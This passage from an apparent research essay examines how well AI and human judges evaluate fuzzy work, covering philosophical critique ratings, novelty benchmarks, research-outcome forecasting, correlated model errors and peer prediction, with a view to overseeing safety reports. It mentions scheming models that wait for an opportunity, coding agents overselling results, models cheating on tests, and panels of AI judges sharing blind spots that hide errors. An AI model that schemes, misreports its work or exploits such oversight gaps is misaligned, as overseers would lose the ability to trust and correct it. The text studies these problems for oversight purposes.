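The guess is plausible, but these comparisons don't test it directly, because nobody varied the models' training data. Every model was also prompted to think step by step, so even the models without special reasoning did some. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of additional reasoning added little, which doesn't mean that reasoning is useless for judging arguments.

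*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* includes a small test of models newer than GPT-5 and Opus 4, comparing ratings given after reasoning with ratings given immediately. Reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, from 0.108 to 0.100. So reasoning seems to help a strong recent model somewhat, at least compared with no reasoning.

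The same researchers trained the Qwen model on the expert ratings. This closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8 on critiques held back from training. Much of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques written by AI models. Before training, Qwen scored 29% of the worthless model-written critiques in one held-out set at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the worthless human-written ones. After training, it scored none of the model-written ones that high.

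This could mean that Qwen had been overrating critiques that were fluent but poorly argued. But the team had deliberately added some model-written critiques that other AI judges overrated, which would exaggerate the difference. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than a few stylistic clues. It learned almost entirely from Cooper's opinions, and its accuracy score measures agreement with her.

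By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index combines the dataset with two other tests. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, compared with an estimated maximum of about 91. On the rated critiques, the best models were well below the estimated maximum, though the researchers loosely expected them to approach it within about a year.

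For the rated critiques, that maximum is about 85 out of 100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge would score below 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise that the judge would have no reason to reproduce. A score of 95 would therefore be a little worrying, because the model would probably have learned to imitate these particular raters, including their mistakes.

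Another test in the index contains 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, all with objectively correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. We would expect this contrast with the rated critiques if models learn checkable reasoning first, but the multiple-choice questions may simply be easier.

### Judging whether research is new

AI judges do much worse at deciding whether an idea is new, a question closer to everyday research. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test called RINoBench from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They turned the reviewers' novelty ratings into a single score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) for each of 1,381 ideas. A model read a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gave a score and its reasons.

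GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17% across the five ratings. Random guesses that followed the actual frequency of each score would get about 20%. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, but always answering 3 would have been off by only 0.86. Its stated reasons looked much better, covering about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new.

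Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none scored above 17.1%. Most of the models almost never chose 1 or 5. The researchers suspected that the models' internal states held more information about an idea's novelty than their scores showed, so they trained a simple classifier to predict the human scores from the internal states of smaller open models. The classifier scored between 20% and 25%, which beat the other methods they tried but isn't far above random guessing, so the evidence that the internal states contain the right score is rather weak.

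The test may explain some of the failure. The reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, while the models saw only a summary of the idea. The reviewers' forms also asked about novelty and significance together. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who ranks ideas well but gives scores close to the middle. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with their own data. Only a few of the strongest models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a judge who gave every critique the average rating, which is partly why the researchers preferred to measure ranking.

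Still, a judge that gives good reasons but a bad verdict is a problem for oversight. Someone reviewing a safety report might find an AI assistant's comments sensible and adopt its conclusion, even though the comments would have supported a different conclusion equally well.

### How often independent reviewers agree

Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers had given similar novelty ratings. This removed 2,875 of 6,410 submissions, or 45%, before any other filtering. Discarding disputed cases gives a cleaner answer key, but it makes the experts look more reliable than they are.

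In 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured disagreement directly by sending 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of the papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

Agreement on 77% of papers sounds quite good, but committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on

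2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

of them. Real committees therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that chance would produce. Splits on 23% of papers also imply that about half of the papers one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. Some of these were close calls. If we ignore differences between decisions that the committees had marked as borderline, disagreement falls to 16.0%.

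The first such experiment, in 2014, gave a similar result. The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits that experiment, reports about 50% agreement on accepted papers, compared with 23.5% for random committees.

These reviewers were much less consistent than the people who rated philosophical critiques, but the tasks were very different. Cooper's group was small, shared a long rubric and judged one objection at a time. A conference reviewer has to weigh a paper's novelty, importance and correctness together to reach a yes or no. Deciding whether to approve a long safety report is more like conference reviewing.

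### What agreement can establish

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If every NeurIPS submission had one right decision, then one of the committees was wrong about each paper on which they split, so the average committee must have been wrong on at least 11.5% of papers. High agreement would not show that the committees were usually right, because they could both be wrong about the same papers.

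Suppose two raters independently sort critiques into sound and unsound, and they agree 92% of the time. Each could be right 96% of the time, with independent errors. But they would also agree 92% of the time if they were both wrong about the same fifth of the critiques and each right about 95% of the rest, which would make each right only 76% of the time overall. More elaborate statistical methods can sometimes estimate error from patterns of agreement, but they also need assumptions about which mistakes the raters share.

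The ratings of the premise 1 critique contain a small shared mistake. Two of the three raters gave the critique a correctness score of 0, which the rubric reserves for critiques in which every statement is wrong. But the critique says that the argument about Aunt Dahlia is logically valid and that it fails to get from "is" to "ought". The premise 2 critique makes both points too, and all three raters gave it full marks for correctness. The mistake hardly affects the loss, and it is noticeable only because the rubric defines a score of 0 so exactly. A shared mistake about how much weight to give an intuition would be much harder to detect.

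The raters may have shared assumptions. By August 2026, the four who had done most of the rating all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

Discussion adds another difficulty, because people may give way to a confident colleague as well as to a good argument. One result suggests that conformity was not the main reason the ratings converged. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Cooper reviewed most of her own, with the judgements of the best AI models to compare against. This alone cut her average loss, measured against the group's eventual average, from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the raters' level after the meetings. She seems to have corrected many ratings just by thinking again. However, she was the most experienced rater and her own scores count towards the average, so part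 of the closeness could come from others moving towards her.

A new group of experts, preferably trained elsewhere, could help settle this by rating the same 52 critiques. If their ratings were closer to the post-discussion scores than to the pre-discussion ones, the discussion probably corrected real mistakes. If not, the original group may only have learned to agree with one another.

Cooper and colleagues can reply that the hardest disagreements came mostly from how people read a text, and much less from their views on the underlying question. In one case, raters with opposite opinions about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is much better evidence than agreement among people who already share a conclusion, because raters who only rewarded critiques they liked would have given different scores. But it is one critique out of 52, and people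 who disagree about a conclusion can still miss the same things about what makes an argument good.

Even perfect ratings of arguments would not settle whether a model is safe. Experts might agree that a critic has refuted an AI agent's argument that results from a small model carry over to a large one, but the large model may still be safe for some other reason. Or they might agree that every critique of the argument fails, but there may be a decisive objection that nobody has thought of. The reviewer of the safety report has to turn such ratings into a probability that the model is scheming, and the rubric has no rule for doing that.

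## Outcomes that arrive later

Experts who rate arguments can't check the final probability a reviewer assigns to her conclusion, but researchers can sometimes check it against later events. When two teams propose rival ways to make a model more honest, nobody knows which will work better. A year later, if someone has tried both, anyone can look up which did.

A test that uses such questions has four steps. The experimenters fix what the judge may know, usually by withholding everything published after a chosen date. They record her verdict so that she can't revise it. They wait for the outcome, or reveal it if they already have it. Then they score the verdict against the outcome.

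If the verdict is a probability *p*, a common way to score it is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A judge who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so most studies ask about past events whose outcomes the experimenters already know. This is easier with AI judges than with people, because experimenters can ask about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the roughly known date when its training data ends.

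### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether experts' ratings of research ideas match the results when the ideas are carried out. In an earlier study, they had collected ideas for new prompting techniques from researchers and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher.

For the new study, 43 experienced researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within the topics they preferred. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews.

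| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, these final differences are not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

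An idea's rating before the work was mostly a poor guide to its rating afterwards, which is a more worrying result for oversight. For AI ideas, the excitement ratings before and after were moderately negatively correlated. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, while the later ones could see that it barely beat a simple alternative. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first had overlooked. In six projects based on AI ideas, the researcher used automatic scoring instead of the planned study with human raters, but leaving these projects out did not change the conclusion.

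The outcome in this study is still an expert rating, although the experts had much better evidence. This matters most for novelty, because trying an idea doesn't make it less original. Yet the novelty ratings of AI ideas fell by about one point, which suggests that disappointing results also lowered reviewers' opinions of other qualities. The study covered only prompting techniques and used a model from 2024. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which collects tests of research agents, lists no later results for this study.

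*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models judge proposals without seeing the results. It reconstructed 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and used the original reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. Twelve models approved, on average, 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered weak. A stricter prompt cut this rate to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the strong proposals. Here too, the answer key consists of opinions, and the reviewers who gave them had seen the complete papers.

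### Predicting which idea will work

Measured results make a more reliable answer key. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training. The researchers compared each pair on at least three benchmarks and counted the idea that won on more of them as the better one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could also search for papers, but only earlier ones.

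The trained model chose correctly 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing. Twenty-five experts also predicted the results of 45 difficult pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than a reviewer would spend on a safety report.

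An individual expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of shared expertise, because if five people each tossed a coin, each would match the majority about 69% of the time.

To make sure the model had not seen the answers, Wen, Si and colleagues tested it on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects in the study of AI and human ideas. The model was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least this well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but weak.

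Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also reached 77% in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a much smaller model trained on pairs from public leaderboards. GPT-5 without this training got 61%. Their main test covers the same years as their training data, so it measures judgement of unfamiliar ideas more than prediction of the future. They report that the skill carried over to results from 2024 onwards in other fields.

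A model can often predict whether a change will help without accurately predicting by how much. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five leading models then predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5's R² also ranged from 0.39 on one task to 0.94 on another, so accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

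Models can predict experimental results much better when they have access to past results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against 2,653 recorded experiments. When Claude Opus 5 could read records from the same research setting, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results rose from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of tests. In one setting, the longest reasoning raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records combined with the shortest reasoning raised it to 0.89.

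Even imperfect predictions can improve research. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used them to choose which experiments an agent should run, which raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the predictor could first run small pilot experiments. These findings suggest that forecasters improve mainly by seeing outcomes, which would make it hard for them to improve on questions where nobody has seen any.

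In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of whether a new model is safe. They tried to predict whether training a particular model on particular data would make it more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned, then trained the models and measured what happened. To imitate forecasts about a new and stronger model, they developed their method on twelve weaker models and tested it on the five most capable.

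Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly for forecasts. The researchers' method had one model inspect the training data, then combined its ratings with simple statistics, such as how often each failure had occurred before. Given one case in which a failure increased and one in which it didn't, this method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The method's forecasts were informative but far from certain.

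The researchers measured misalignment by how often models picked the bad answer to multiple-choice questions. When they used the method to remove suspect training data, models usually did better on these questions but showed little improvement in Petri's simulated conversations. An accurate forecast of multiple-choice answers can therefore be of little help to developers in predicting how a model will behave in use.

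### Completed research as a test bed

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on whole research projects that people finished after the models' knowledge cutoffs. These projects contain many fuzzy decisions, and the experimenters know how they turned out. Experimenters could give an agent the code, drafts and meeting notes up to some point and compare its continuation with what the human researchers did. They could also ask it to predict the conclusions. Alternatively, non-experts could try to reproduce the results with help from agents, under different arrangements for reviewing the work. Older models would be useful for some of these experiments because more research has been completed since their cutoffs.

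A related proposal is meant for safety reports that rest on too much research for anyone to read. One agent would condense the research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Accurate predictions would show that the condensed version had preserved the conclusions, but not that the conclusions were right.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a six-day experiment that resembles the first of these tests. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams who were preparing conference papers. It did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress on the research problem, and experts rejected both.

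Comparing an agent's work with the human project is hard to interpret, because an agent that takes a different route may have found a better one. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a larger scale in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers from 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers covered one another's. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing the source, the AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most were weaker and not just different.

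*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 AI-generated ideas by whether similar papers appeared over the next 30 months and how much attention those papers received. Among ideas from a system that could search the literature, those an AI judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. This may be true, but we would expect some negative correlation even with a perfect judge of novelty, because unusual ideas are less likely to resemble papers published soon afterward. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a window of only three months and explicitly treats its score as a measure of whether people pursued an idea, not of its scientific value.

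### Naming the refuting result in advance

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that scoring against later papers penalises good ideas that nobody happened to pursue. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, doesn't use later papers. A model reads four related papers and writes a proposal in six parts:

- a gap in the literature
- a hypothesis
- the smallest experiment that could test the hypothesis
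- the measurement that would decide the matter
- the result that would support the hypothesis
- the result that would refute it

In one example, the papers disagree about how a model should answer questions about long documents. One credits a method that retrieves relevant passages and then reasons about them, while another claims that retrieving more text is enough. The better proposal kept the amount of retrieved text equal, counted unsupported claims in the answers, and stated which result would count against the hypothesis.

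Four models wrote proposals for 200 sets of papers. An AI judge compared the proposals in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and picked the same winner both times for 950 of 1,200 pairs. Three computer-science students assessed a sample of the pairs. The students' majority agreed with the judge on 34 of the 39 pairs where both had a clear preference, although the students often disagreed with one another.

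The refuting result rarely separated good proposals from bad ones. It was the only deciding factor in one of 180 detailed comparisons. The models could nearly always name an acceptable refuting result, and they differed more in whether their experiments were small and practical.

Stating what result would refute a proposal makes it testable but does not test it. The researchers ran none of the experiments, and they describe testability as necessary for success but not predictive of it. A reviewer could still use the requirement by asking the agent which finding would make it withdraw its claim that the new model is not scheming. If the agent names an experiment that people can safely run, she can order it. If the only finding it would accept is that the model has taken an opportunity to do serious harm, she knows that the claim has no safe test.

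### What settled questions leave out

Tests on past outcomes can fail if the judge has access to the answer. Jiang set the cutoff between past and future papers at June 2023 but used a model whose training data ran until December 2023. This six-month overlap means the model could have been trained on some of the papers later used to score its ideas, though Jiang's paper calls it a safety margin. According to *PreScience* (2026), many existing datasets do not ensure that the papers to be predicted come after a model's training cutoff. Descriptions of ideas can also reveal the result, so Mule and colleagues checked their test set by hand to remove such statements.

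Some studies check whether leaked answers raise models' scores. Zhong and colleagues found that models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did, so leaked papers probably don't explain the scores. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares models that can search only earlier papers with models that can also search later ones. The difference in scores shows how much of a good score could come from finding the answer instead of predicting it.

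Published results also over-represent success. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 20 work, and they publish 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures. A judge who predicts success every time will be right on 75% of the published ideas but only 20% of all 100. Comparing ideas in pairs reduces this problem, because one idea in each pair has to lose. But the loser is often an established method that somebody thought worth comparing against, so hopeless ideas are still missing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang avoided this bias by having people carry out ideas without first selecting the promising ones, and Bansal and colleagues included changes that made the score worse.

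Even with secrecy and complete records, the sample would include only questions that later results could settle, mostly within a year or two. Nearly all the prediction studies are about whether some change raises or lowers a score. Later results may never settle conceptual questions, or how much weight a reviewer should have given to an experiment on a small model.

### Safe feedback and direct feedback

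Some questions could be settled only by the disaster that everyone wants to prevent. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes a trade-off between how safe feedback is and how directly it measures the goal. Training an AI system to make money involves a mild version of this trade-off. A developer could reward the system for profits in a simulated trading account, for profits in a real one, or for raising the value of a company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more, but the losses are financial or legal, and even a careless company could survive several. Vague work, such as writing a good document about company culture, also affects profits eventually.

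The most direct test of alignment is to release a very capable system and watch what it does, which is unsafe. The safest feedback comes from proxies such as expert approval. Griffin suspects there may be little between these two options. If so, automated alignment research could fail to keep up with capabilities research, even if alignment is solvable.

Griffin identifies two cruxes: how much we can learn from experiments on today's models about systems far more capable than people, and how continuous progress from one model to the next will be. A reader replied that progress has been rapid but very continuous, and that the gaps between models are shrinking as companies release them more often. On this view, each new model is only a little more capable than one people have already observed, so its failures should be informative and survivable. The research programme that Bowkis and colleagues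 sketch also relies on small steps between generations.

Some evidence supports this view. Chen, Lee and colleagues predicted the behaviour of stronger models from experiments on weaker ones with some success. People have also noticed overselling during ordinary use of coding agents, before it did much damage.

Behaviour can change suddenly even when ability grows gradually. Scheming models that wait for a good opportunity look safe until one of them is strong enough to act, so the first informative outcome could be a catastrophe.

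There are also too few model generations to test a forecast of a rare event. A reviewer might put the risk of scheming at 1% for each of ten successive models. If the risks are independent and she is right, the chance that all ten are safe is about 90%. If the true risk is 5% per model, the chance is still about 60%. Ten safe models would therefore barely distinguish the two risk levels, even if somebody could confirm that the models were safe. More frequent releases would add cases but leave less time to observe one model before deciding about the next.

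Gradual progress helps more with failures that don't depend on whether a model could seize power, such as cheating on tests and misreporting its work. It also makes it possible to test the reviewer. Before each release, she could record probabilities for dozens of findings that should arrive within months, such as whether outside testers will discover a certain kind of deception or how often users will report false claims of success. Scoring these forecasts would reveal serious overconfidence much sooner than a single forecast about scheming could. If she did badly, it would be hard to trust her on scheming, though she could still be wrong about it after doing well.

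## Estimating error from agreement and consistency

Forecasts can test a reviewer only on questions that events will settle. On other questions, her verdicts may be the only data available. But if several judges rate the same cases, their verdicts alone can sometimes show how often each judge is wrong. Three judges are enough, given a strong assumption about how they make mistakes, but two are too few because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies.

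### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same large set of reports. Assume that each judge errs equally often on sound and unsound reports, and that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a report says nothing about whether the others got it wrong too. Judges 1 and 2, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore

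*a*₁₂ = *p*₁·*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)·(1 − *p*₂)

The algebra is easier on a scale where a coin toss scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Let *e*₁ = 2·*p*₁ − 1 and *c*₁₂ = 2·*a*₁₂ − 1, and likewise for the other judges and pairs. Substituting these into the equation above gives *c*₁₂ = *e*₁·*e*₂. Then *c*₁₂·*c*₁₃ equals *e*₁²·*e*₂·*e*₃, and dividing by *c*₂₃ = *e*₂·*e*₃ leaves *e*₁². So

*e*₁ = √(*c*₁₂·*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

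Every term on the right comes from agreement rates, which anyone can measure. For example, if judges 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they agree at rates of 0.74 (judges 1 and 2), 0.66 (1 and 3) and 0.62 (2 and 3). These rates give *c* values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *e*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9.

The square root could be negative. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same rates as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so we also have to assume the judges do better than chance.

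Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from that guess. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method allows each judge to have different error rates on sound and unsound reports, so it can estimate *f*, the share of unsound reports that a judge approves. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that, for a related problem in medicine, two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate error rates if both are used in two populations with different rates of disease and each test is as accurate in one population as in the other.

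Both methods keep the assumption of independent errors, and this is the assumption most likely to fail.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose all three judges are wrong on the same 20% of the reports, perhaps because those reports use an argument that convinces all three. On the other 80%, they behave as before. Their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696, and the formula gives the estimates in the last row.

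| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy outside the blind spot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True accuracy on all reports | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The blind spot lowered every judge's accuracy but raised every estimate of it. The weakest judge is barely better than a coin toss, but now seems to be right more than three-quarters of the time.

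More reports would not correct this. If all three judges had been right on that 20% because those reports were easy, their agreement rates would have been exactly the same, but Judge 1's true accuracy would have been 0.92 instead of 0.72.

Adding a fourth judge can at least show that the errors are not independent. If they were independent, *c*₁₂·*c*₃₄ would equal *c*₁₃·*c*₂₄. With a fourth judge who has the same blind spot and is right on 60% of the other reports, the two products are 0.154 and 0.135. With enough data, an analyst would notice the difference but still could not tell whether the judges share mistakes or just find the same reports easy.

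### How far language models err together

Developers often use several AI models as judges in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed in 60% of these cases on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

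We should expect some of this agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

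Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore calculate

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

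where the expected figure is for independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy. AI judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate those models were. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

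The same study found that weak-to-strong training helped more when the supervisor and the student made different mistakes. This affects how to interpret PGR (performance gap recovered), which treats a student trained on true labels as the ceiling. That student gained 11.2 points in this study, but Goel and colleagues put the real ceiling at 14.1 points because the weak supervisor correctly answered some questions that this student got wrong.

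Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a vote. Kohli (2026) measured this loss in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using a panel of nine AI models from seven companies. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Individual models were right between 64% and 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

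Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*)

independent judges. Here *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Keeping only one model from each company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

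All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene method was 70.7% accurate on the 1,000 items, worse than a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than majority vote on one of three other datasets. Kohli suggests that the method misjudges error rates when judges are highly correlated, as in the blind-spot example.

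Some of these mistakes are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the items. But the panel was still worth only about two votes on a different test with fixed right answers, and 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are no longer the strongest available, and newer panels could be worth even less if errors keep becoming more similar as models improve, though nobody has shown that this trend continues.

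Agreement works much better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 attempts by one of the models. This picked a correct answer for 56.7% of 30 competition problems, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer among the 12 attempts. No method of choosing could have done better, because all 12 attempts at the other problems were wrong.

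Liu also measured how often the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer, an error that checking for agreement cannot detect. This happened on 0.4% of problems in a standard mathematics test, 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad test with ten options each. Models that make different mistakes rarely agree on a mathematics problem because it has many possible wrong answers, while a multiple-choice question has only a few. When judges decide whether a safety report is sound, there is only one wrong answer, so any two who are mistaken will agree.

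The paper gives a formula that predicts the accuracy of a panel's consensus, usually to within about three percentage points. The formula uses the models' average accuracy, the correlation of their errors and how often they share a mistake, all of which require an answer key to measure. Fuzzy tasks have no answer key, so the formula shows what would make agreement on them trustworthy, but we can't use it to check whether a particular panel's agreement can be trusted.

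Some of the shared mistakes may instead be flaws in the answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 of roughly 12,000 questions in the ten-option test. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. An error in the key would produce this pattern, but so would a misconception common to all the models, and someone has to work through each question to find out which it is.

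Shared knowledge cannot explain all of the correlation. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Knowledge could not help the models choose, yet the choices of some pairs had correlations as high as 0.35. In the same study, five models answered yes-or-no questions 25 times each, and no way of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than asking once. The researchers call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting, but Liu's results suggest the opposite, because all wrong answers to such a question are the same.

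### Peer prediction

Even if agreement is a poor measure of truth, it could give people or models a reason to be honest. Economists developed peer prediction for surveys whose responses nobody can check. The method rewards an answer according to how it relates to other people's answers.

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. A woman who enjoyed a film will usually expect it to be more popular than someone who hated it would. She therefore expects her real opinion to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to score best by reporting it.

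A later rule, called Surprisingly Popular, uses the same information to choose an answer. Suppose people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' example, 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer but realise that most people don't, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

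0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% actually said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it. The rule can therefore overturn a mistaken majority, but only if a minority knows the truth and knows that most people will get it wrong.

A group of language models may not include such a minority. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the rule to models, it helped on some tests and hurt on others, and on 100 questions about future events it did no better than chance. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four models judge 871 pieces of code review. Every version of Prelec's method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But these versions reduced the error in the panel's stated confidence by 21% to 32%, so they may be more useful for deciding how far to trust a verdict than for choosing one.

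Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train models. In their method, a small model called the expert estimates the probability that one participant will give a particular answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

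If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.69. Each participant's total comes from many such pairings. The expert only has to predict what the others will say, not know the right answer or judge who is honest.

The researchers proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They also proved that no other equilibrium leaves participants better off. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

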